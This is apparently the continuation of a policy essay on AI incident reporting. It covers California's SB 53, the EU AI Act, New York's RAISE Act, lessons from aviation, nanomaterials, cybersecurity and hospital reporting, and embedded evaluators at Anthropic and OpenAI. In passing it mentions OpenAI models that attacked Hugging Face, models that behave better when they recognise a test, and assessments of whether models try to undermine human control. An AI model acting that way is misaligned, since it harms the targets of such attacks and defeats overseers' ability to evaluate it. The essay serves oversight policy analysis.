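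The Commission can respond to a thin report more forcefully than Cal OES can. The AI Act lets it demand information from model developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules or supplying misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. Facing that fine, the company in the earlier example would do better to report its incident if it saw at least a 3.2% chance of getting caught. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

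Europe's rules do not guarantee a thorough explanation either. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research group GovAI, notes that the rules require no independent investigation of an incident. It also points out that the public learned of the recent cases from companies, victims, researchers and government testers, although several places already had reporting laws.

### Three days, five or fifteen

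New York will have the shortest general deadline for reporting incidents when its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasted New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days while both laws were still bills. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's but kept a shorter deadline, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

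The breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which OpenAI had recorded by 12 August, shows what a deadline could achieve. If each rule had covered the breach and OpenAI had learned of it on 12 August, the reporting deadlines would have been as follows.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
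| California | 15 days | 27 August |
| No rule (what happened) | No limit | 10 September |

Even under California's deadline, the report would have arrived two weeks earlier. But under the New York rule, it would still have arrived 57 days after the break-in, because OpenAI took so long to notice. The reports would also have gone to officials in New York, Brussels or California, who would have had to warn Australia.

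New York's reporting deadline may seldom apply. In its comparison of the state laws, the accounting firm KPMG describes New York's definition of a critical safety incident in terms very close to California's, with the theft of model weights counting only if it leads to death or injury. If New York's officials read their law as Cal OES reads SB 53, it would not cover another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The state would probably learn more from a wider definition than from giving companies 12 fewer days to report.

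### Few filings to inspect

The most direct way to test for minimal compliance is to read what companies file, but outsiders can't do this under SB 53 because incident reports and summaries of internal use are both confidential. Cal OES's annual report on incidents will combine the cases and remove the companies' names, so readers won't be able to tell a detailed filing from a two-sentence one.

The reports that companies made under President Biden's 2023 executive order are no easier to judge. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of these models had to tell the government about their current and planned training and how they protected it, who held the model weights and how well those were protected, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

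In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel these reports. In September the Commerce Department proposed making them quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order. Neither the department nor the companies published the reports, so the public can't tell whether they were candid or perfunctory.

California's AB 2013 offers a better test because companies must publish their answers. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post documentation about their training data, according to the California Legislature's digest of *SB 53*. The law asks for a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. A developer that listed public web pages, licensed material and user data would in a sense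 have named its sources, but nobody could identify any dataset from that list.

A brief summary of this kind would not prove that the company had broken the law, since the law requires only a "high-level" one. A better measure is whether outsiders know more than before. Training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, published just before the duty began. If scores in that area barely rise in later editions, that would be good evidence of minimal compliance.

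The evidence so far supports some parts of the minimal-compliance claim much better than others. Narrow definitions clearly kept important events out of California's reporting system. The Midas dispute and RubyGems suggest that companies may read ambiguous rules in their own favour, but no regulator has publicly ruled against OpenAI in either case. The prediction that companies will test less to avoid reporting comes from economic models, and nobody has shown that an AI company has done this.

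Some evidence also indicates that a legal minimum does not discourage companies from volunteering more. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that it did not cover. They might have disclosed even more without the law, but nothing in their behaviour suggests it.

### What a legal duty adds

A law can cover companies that would never report voluntarily. California's legislature gave this as a reason for SB 53, finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. A large enough developer that ignores CAISI's invitations must still publish a safety framework under California law, and the Attorney General can sue it if it does not.

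SB 53 also makes some voluntary statements more trustworthy. Its ban on materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk should apply to blog posts and system cards, because it is not limited to documents the law requires. The theory of unravelling depends on companies being unable to lie about what they disclose, and the ban brings them closer to that condition. It would have covered OpenAI's narrowly worded July statement about which models had attacked Hugging Face only if that statement was misleading about catastrophic risk.

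Compelled reporting also makes omissions easier to see. If a company redacts part of a document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers of an ordinary system card may not know that anything is missing. The law also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report violations to the Attorney General, though legislators removed contractors from this protection.

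Lawmakers can strengthen a weak reporting duty, and California has started to. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked officials to study a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include loss of control. They reported two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, state-set safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's development.

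These were still only recommendations in early December, more than four months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had published its own voluntary reporting framework within two months. Bauer-Kahan promised bills at an October hearing (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*), but Newsom leaves office in January, so a new governor will probably decide whether to sign them. The Institute for Law & AI would let Cal OES add new kinds of incident without waiting for the legislature.

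Congress could also take the decision away from California. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write the main state laws into federal law and then stop states from setting their own rules, according to the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A national duty would apply to every American developer, but if Congress copied SB 53's current definition of an incident, California could no longer fix it.

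## What happened when other industries reported voluntarily?

Governments have asked for voluntary reports of dangers in aviation, new materials, computer security and pollution, with very uneven results. American aviation workers filed more than 94,000 reports in 2017, while a British scheme for nanomaterials received 11 submissions in two years. American hospitals are a useful comparison because the law requires them to report some of the harm their patients suffer.

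### Why pilots confess to NASA

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA (2021) says that the United pilots told their company but that no system existed for sharing the warning with other airlines. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it didn't know what to do with United's report.

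The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can use it to report a mistake or a near miss. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. FAA Safety Briefing (2010), the regulator's magazine, explains that pilots may hesitate to admit a possible violation, so NASA acts as a neutral recipient and removes identifying details before passing reports on.

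Reporters also get some protection from punishment. Under a regulation quoted by NASA (2016), the FAA will not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person told NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had a clean record for the previous five years. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace and suspects that a controller noticed therefore has a strong reason to file.

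By May 2017, NASA's aviation safety reporting system had received over 1.3 million reports (NASA, 2017). They led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation at critical moments such as landing. But NASA can't make full use of so many reports. The system's director told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20%, and that funding had been flat since 1997. Officials also can't use the number of reports to measure how often something happens, because a cluster of reports about one airport might mean that the airport is dangerous or that its pilots are conscientious about reporting.

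ASRS collects voluntary reports of the smaller events that precede accidents. The FAA does not depend on it to learn about crashes, because aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Crashes are also hard to hide, so officials would usually learn of the worst failures even if nobody reported them.

In the voluntary Aviation Safety Action Programs, the airline, the FAA and usually a union review employees' reports together. An airline will normally avoid a fine if it discloses its own violation before the FAA finds it and then fixes the problem.

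This last arrangement is the closest to what AI companies do, and it has failed badly at least once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying the planes for several days afterwards. Two FAA inspectors took the case to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. Southwest had volunteered the information early, but the supervisor was too close to the airline to act on it.

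### Eleven submissions on nanomaterials

In the mid-2000s governments had much the same problem with nanomaterials that they now have with AI. Companies were already selling nanomaterials, and officials knew too little to write good rules. These materials contain particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, far thinner than a human hair. At that size a familiar chemical can become stronger or more reactive, which makes it useful but may also make it more hazardous.

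Britain's environment department, Defra, launched a Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006 to gather evidence for a debate about controls on nanomaterials. It had sent its plans to more than 120 organisations and received 37 replies (Defra, 2009). The scheme drew only 11 submissions before it closed in September 2008, according to *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009), an article by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Two came from academia. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, noted that nobody had submitted anything in the latest quarter, and that Defra was helping to pay for a telephone survey to find out more about the companies.

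EPA, Defra's American counterpart, tried harder to get companies to take part. According to its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), EPA wrote to, called or met with over 150 companies and 11 trade associations. It asked companies to describe the nanomaterials they made or used under a basic programme that began in January 2008, and to sponsor new safety tests as well under an in-depth programme. By December, 29 companies and associations had described 123 materials, more than 50 of which came from one laboratory supplier, Strem Chemicals.

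EPA then estimated what it was missing by comparing the submissions with a catalogue of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products. These sources suggested that companies were probably making nanoscale versions of about 91 existing chemicals for commercial use. The submissions covered 28 of them and reported commercial production of only 15. When EPA counted each size and form of a chemical separately, it concluded that volunteers had left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. This was a rough estimate, because the catalogue mixed research materials with commercial ones and nobody had verified the sellers' descriptions.

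EPA still considered the programme a success. It had learned things about uses, manufacturing and safety precautions that it could not otherwise have learned within a year. But very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the materials in the environment, which EPA most needed to judge the risk. Only four companies agreed to join the in-depth programme. EPA took this as a sign that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily. The economics of disclosure would predict this reluctance when a test is expensive and might produce bad news.

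A compulsory rule did not take effect until August 2017, 12 years after EPA's first public meeting about a voluntary programme. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) requires companies to report once on each material's identity, production, use and likely exposure, along with any health and safety information they have. It does not require new tests, so it could not fill the most important gap. It also exempts small manufacturers and small quantities made for research. The rule covers a material only if its size gives it a new property and that property is one reason for making it at that size.

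EPA had expected about 285 respondents a year under the rule, but its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal of an Existing ICR Collection* (2024) reported only 27 submissions in three years. EPA's forecast had taken into account that companies had already been required to report their older materials. There may have been fewer new materials than EPA expected, or the narrow definition may have excluded them. Some companies may also have ignored the rule.

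France imposed a broader duty and got many more reports. In the first round, in 2013, 933 companies and other organisations made 3,409 declarations, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a research foundation. But when the French health and safety agency ANSES later analysed 52,000 reports, it found that 90% of the data on properties such as particle size were unusable. ANSES partly blamed the flexibility that companies were given at the start to help them declare. The French government learned who was handling nanomaterials, which neither voluntary scheme had achieved, but it still knew little about the materials.

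### Cyber threats and one large contributor

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, American companies could choose to share indicators of cyber threats, such as the internet address an attacker uses. The law protects companies from lawsuits over what they share and exempts the information from public records requests. In 2016 the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes indicators between government and companies in real time.

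*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, shows how participation changed.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The collapse in 2022 happened mostly because a single federal participant left, which had been sharing about 9 million indicators. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the participant left because of unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it,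 the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

The inspector general criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. An earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), found limited progress in improving the quality of the information. In 2025 the inspector general asked 135 participants for feedback, and only 10 gave any. Those 10 found the service useful.

Officials also can't tell from indicators who has been breached, because a company can share an attacker's address without admitting that the attacker got in. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye disclosed a break-in that it had no general legal duty to report. The break-in exposed a Russian spying campaign that the government had missed for months inside several federal agencies. The following May, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. CISA's acting director told senators that the company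 had not contacted his agency, which heard about the attack from the FBI.

Congress responded in March 2022 with a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA can subpoena a company that does not report. The law also keeps some of the attractions of voluntary reporting by exempting reports from public records requests and limiting their use in lawsuits and regulatory enforcement. A similar law for AI would give developers much of the protection they might want in return for candour, without letting them decide whether to report.

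Neither law has provided information reliably. Congress let the 2015 law lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it in November with a short extension. The 2022 law's reporting duty could not begin until CISA issued a final rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, so no company yet had to report three and a half years after Congress created the duty.

### When does self-reporting mean good behaviour?

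A government may also want to know whether a company that joins a voluntary programme is more careful. Two studies of environmental programmes reached different conclusions.

American chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Their trade association required all members to participate. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and to report their progress to the association. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical firms and found that members improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what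 the programme requires. The association later required its members to obtain outside certification.

King and Lenox could test the programme because the law separately required facilities to report their toxic releases to a federal register. Members' reports to their own association would not have been enough. AI has no equivalent register, so nobody can run the same test on the companies that signed the White House's 2023 commitments.

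The second programme was the EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had shifted inspections away from these companies, and the results suggested that this was justified.

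The difference probably comes from what the companies had to do. Joining Responsible Care meant making general promises, whereas a company using the Audit Policy had to admit a specific violation and fix it, knowing that EPA could inspect the site. OpenAI's account of a particular break-in is therefore better evidence of care than its president's signature on the 2026 accord. But Toffel and Short studied companies under detailed environmental laws enforced by inspectors, so their result may not apply to AI companies without comparable laws or inspectors.

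### Hospitals that had to report

A legal duty to report does not guarantee good reporting either. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined the records of 770 patients who had left hospital in October 2018. All had Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. The reviewers found 299 cases in which care had harmed a patient. They then asked the hospitals which of these cases they had recorded in their own systems and which they had reported to anyone else.

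A companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had failed to record about half of the harm. Staff often used narrow definitions of harm and did not think an event qualified. Hospitals had still improved since October 2008, when their systems caught an estimated 14% of cases. HHS OIG's earlier study, which covered that month, found that staff had not recognised 62% of all cases as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

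Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 cases they had recorded, and they reported five. They should have reported eight cases to states but reported one. Two of the cases they failed to report to states had contributed to patients' deaths. If hospitals recorded half of all reportable harm and reported a third of that, the authorities learned of about one case in six. The sample is small, but an earlier study by the inspector general found an even lower rate of reporting to states.

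Confusion seems to explain much of this. One hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although the reviewers found it had developed more than three days after admission. Hospitals can lose 1% of their Medicare payments if they don't routinely report certain infections, but such a penalty does little when staff wrongly believe they have nothing to report. AI companies could make the same mistake when they judge whether California's SB 53 covers an incident.

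The duty to report may still have helped. Hospitals reported 33% of the recorded cases they had to report, compared with 9% (seven of 79) of those they could choose whether to report. The compulsory cases included some of the most serious, so the duty may not explain the whole difference. The 9% also leaves out reports to patient safety organisations, which the law keeps confidential.

### Which conditions hold for AI companies?

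| Programme | Who reports | Participation | What the reporter gains | Duty underneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (ASRS) | Individual workers | 94,302 reports in 2017 | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Accidents and certain serious incidents |
| British nanomaterials scheme | Companies and academics | 11 submissions in two years | Little beyond goodwill | General chemicals law |
| American nanomaterials programme | Companies and trade associations | 29 by December 2008 | Little beyond goodwill | Notices for new chemicals |
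| Cyber indicators | Companies and public bodies | 105 in 2024 | Others' indicators and legal protection | Federal incident duty not yet in force in October 2025 |
| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | All members of the trade association | A better reputation | Toxic releases |
| EPA Audit Policy | Companies | Thousands of facilities | Lower penalties | Environmental laws and inspections |
| Hospital reporting | Hospitals | 5 of 15 required cases | Avoiding payment cuts | The reporting is compulsory |

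Aviation benefits from having many potential reporters. Suppose 100 pilots encounter the same badly marked runway and each has only a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If five AI companies encounter the same danger and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance is only 23%. To match the pilots, each company would need about a 64% chance of reporting. If only one company knows about the danger, no other company can report it.

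The companies' employees are more like pilots than the companies themselves are, since 100 people at one developer might know about the same problem. A neutral body could collect their reports, as NASA does for pilots. But removing names would protect employees less well, because a manager could often recognise an incident that only a small team had seen. Immunity would also help them less. A pilot fears losing a licence that the FAA controls, whereas an AI engineer mainly fears losing a job, which a regulator's promise not to prosecute would not prevent.

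Immunity might appeal more to companies, since a developer with an undisclosed incident might well report it in return for protection from lawsuits. The FAA can make this kind of offer because it enforces the rules that pilots break. CAISI enforces no rules against developers and has no power over the states, so Congress would have to create the protection, as it did for cyber incidents in 2022.

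The legal duty to report incidents, which underlies voluntary reporting in aviation, is also much weaker for AI, since California did not apply SB 53 even to the Hugging Face attack. Unlike an aircraft accident, which leaves wreckage, an AI model's misbehaviour may leave only logs that its developer controls.

Those logs matter because officials overseeing the other industries needed independent records to discover how much had gone unreported. EPA had product databases, and the health department's inspector general had patients' files. Governments have no such record of the models that AI companies use internally, so a reporting programme could miss 90% of them, as EPA's probably did with nanomaterials, without anyone in government realising.

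Low participation may be a smaller problem with AI companies than it was for EPA with the makers of nanomaterials. There are so few leading American AI developers that an official can telephone them all in an afternoon. The largest can easily afford staff to write reports, and five already have agreements with CAISI. But with so few companies, each one matters more. The cyber-sharing service lost about 9 million indicators when one participant left, though another contributor could later restore most of the volume. If the developer of the most capable model ended its agreement with CAISI, the other four could not tell officials what that model was able to do.

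## Can voluntary disclosure be made checkable?

Governments have no records of their own on what happens inside an AI company, but an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works at the company with staff-like access, can read the company's records. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit some embedded assessors, although no law required it.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

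Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test, so records of its ordinary work can reveal more. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's own account of the attack supports the argument.

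In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had started work. They have desks and company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

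METR had worked under worse terms shortly before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could redact any of their review or stop them from publishing it. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who know that a company can block their work may write more cautiously from the start, and readers can't detect that.

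### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's access produced information about internal use that governments otherwise find very hard to get. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

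Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out the uncertainty around it, which an official planning for faster progress would most need to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

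In a second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

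METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they seldom do with a system card. But they have to take METR's word for the conclusions. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might disagree.

Redactions like these may well become more common as assessors get closer to the information that governments most want. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted few important redactions. The October assessment dealt with the speed of Anthropic's research, which matters more to its competitors.

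In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has acknowledged the ties. Its record is somewhat reassuring, though. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found the company's evidence inadequate and caught it counting a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion only because other evidence supported it. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because no law would stop Anthropic from asking METR to leave.

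### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI can redact confidential information from all four organisations' reports and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | AI's effect on the speed of research, and other risks | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
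| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, including during internal use (six people, four months) | OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run at first |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour (six weeks) | Can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
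| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce admits in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

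The limits on scope matter more than the small size of the teams. If 20 of a company's 1,000 records of agents' work show serious misbehaviour, an assessor who reads 100 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. If the company chooses the 100 records, the chance may be zero. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's training run, which should protect it from this kind of selection, but only for that run. Transluce can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so officials will at least know where to ask further questions.

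Assessors also have limited contact with employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

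These rules would make it hard to investigate another case like Hugging Face. An engineer might tell Apollo that managers had ignored a warning. If OpenAI refused to confirm it and Apollo found no other evidence, Apollo could report the refusal but not the warning. The rule prevents an assessor from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence about its managers' conduct, which the company had already kept out of METR and Redwood's review of the attack.

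The possible delays are better justified, because a company may need time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it. But a government that receives only the published report must also wait, even if it could have used a private warning.

OpenAI could end the access without cancelling the agreements, by letting the pilots expire. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details. The companies also choose their assessors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One proposal in the talks would have stopped evaluators from working at two companies at once. That would have reduced the risk of leaks, but made it harder for one team to notice that a company lacked a safeguard its competitor had.

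### Do the findings reach governments?

Governments can read whatever the assessors publish, but neither company has announced that a government will automatically receive the full findings. Transluce will give its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR works with Britain's AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, but these partnerships alone do not entitle METR to pass on a company's confidential material.

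On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on the speed of the company's research. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, saying the redacted information could help other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

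Byrne (2026) replied the same day, pointing out that a good reason not to publish something isn't necessarily a reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence. He asked to see the report on those terms by 11 December. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks from Parliament, but it could address that by letting AISI's specialists read the report and advise the committee. White did not offer this.

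Companies could fix much of this problem by allowing assessors to send full reports to a named agency, such as CAISI or AISI. The agency would get the evidence confidentially, and could receive urgent findings before the public version was ready. Companies would still have to consent, and an assessor's report to CAISI might not be shared beyond the White House. But the added burden on companies would be small, since they already give CAISI access to unreleased models.

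### From a moral duty to a yearly audit

An embedded assessor studies whatever the agreement allows, whereas an auditor checks a company against a fixed standard. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a promise of independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding". He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, although the accord relies on outsiders doing so.

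The accord may have had some effect. Anthropic mentioned it when announcing METR's access, and OpenAI presented its four agreements as a way of meeting it. But Amodei and Altman had both promised embedded assessors before they or their colleagues went to the White House, so the companies might have gone ahead anyway. A better test of the accord will be whether the signatories that had made no such promise also admit auditors.

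Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. A company will not be able to stop them because it dislikes the findings, as it could with a voluntary pilot. The law also covers large developers that would never have invited an assessor.

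Yearly audits are slow for this industry. A company could start using a model internally just after one audit and replace it before the next. The auditor might find it in the records, but officials would learn about it months late. Audits are therefore better for checking whether monitoring and reporting systems work than for telling a government about the company's newest model.

The standard an auditor applies also matters, because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan can give a good report to a company with a weak plan. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If two competent auditors would reach different conclusions about the same company, a government can't learn much from either, and a company that can choose between them will prefer the more lenient one.

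### Punishing lies and punishing silence

Anthropic has proposed making it unlawful for a developer to make false statements about its compliance with its safety commitments, and California's SB 53 already contains a similar ban. Such a ban would make voluntary statements more trustworthy and place little burden on honest companies, but it would not make companies disclose more.

Suppose a company has failed a safety test and would lose $20 million in business by admitting it. If the company says nothing, customers become a little suspicious and it loses $5 million. If it falsely claims to have passed, it has a 20% chance of getting caught, in which case it loses the $20 million and pays any fine. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

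| Penalties | Admitting the failure | Lying | Saying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| $10 million for lying | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| $100 million for lying | 20 | 24 | 5 |
| $100 million for lying and $20 million for refusing to answer | 20 | 24 | 25 |

With no penalties, a company that cares only about money will lie. A $10 million fine for lying makes silence cheaper, and raising the fine to $100 million has no further effect because a silent company never pays it. The company admits the failure only when it also faces a penalty for refusing to answer. That penalty is easier to enforce because an official can see when a question has gone unanswered. Both penalties are necessary, since without a fine for lying, a company that had to answer would lie again. At California's maximum fine of $1 million, lying would still be the cheapest choice, costing the company $4.2 million.

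A ban on false statements would also miss accurate statements that mislead by omission, unless a court found that the omission made them false. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2", for example, would be very hard to prosecute. METR added the missing context because it had access to the private report.

Employees may already know what a company has kept quiet, and they can reveal it. A ban on lying helps them, since whistleblower laws often protect people who report a breach of the law. If a company lies about following its safety plan and the lie is legal, an employee who exposes it may have no protection. An engineer who reveals that the company has kept quiet about a dangerous model may not be reporting a violation either, so protection should also cover warnings of serious danger.

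Whistleblowers are still an irregular source of information. Their main value may be deterrence, because a manager who knows that any of 100 engineers could safely call a regulator has more reason to report a problem first.

### A legal minimum beneath voluntary sharing

Governments could require every large developer to disclose a small amount of information and continue to ask them to volunteer the rest. Aviation works this way, with mandatory reporting of accidents and voluntary reporting of lesser mistakes.

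A minimum reporting requirement could make companies more willing to cooperate. At present, a developer that publishes its incidents looks worse than a competitor that hides them. If both had to report serious incidents, the candid one would lose less by adding details. A regulator with rules to enforce can also offer leniency in return for candour, as the FAA does with pilots.

A minimum could also discourage voluntary cooperation. Lawyers may treat the required list as the most the company should tell anyone. Engineers may stop talking freely to officials who could use their words in an enforcement case. Companies that cooperate in the hope of avoiding a law have less reason to continue once it passes.

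The evidence for crowding out is mostly theoretical or indirect. The D.C. Circuit's judges expected volunteers to stop sharing information if the government exposed it, and in economic models, strict disclosure rules can discourage testing. Companies' behaviour in 2026 suggests the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily reported incidents beyond what SB 53 required, and OpenAI kept publishing cases after state attorneys general warned that it might have broken the law. Both companies then accepted embedded assessors. This doesn't prove that a law encourages openness, since public anger over the attacks could explain much of the behaviour. SB 53 is also a weak law, and a stricter one might have a different effect.

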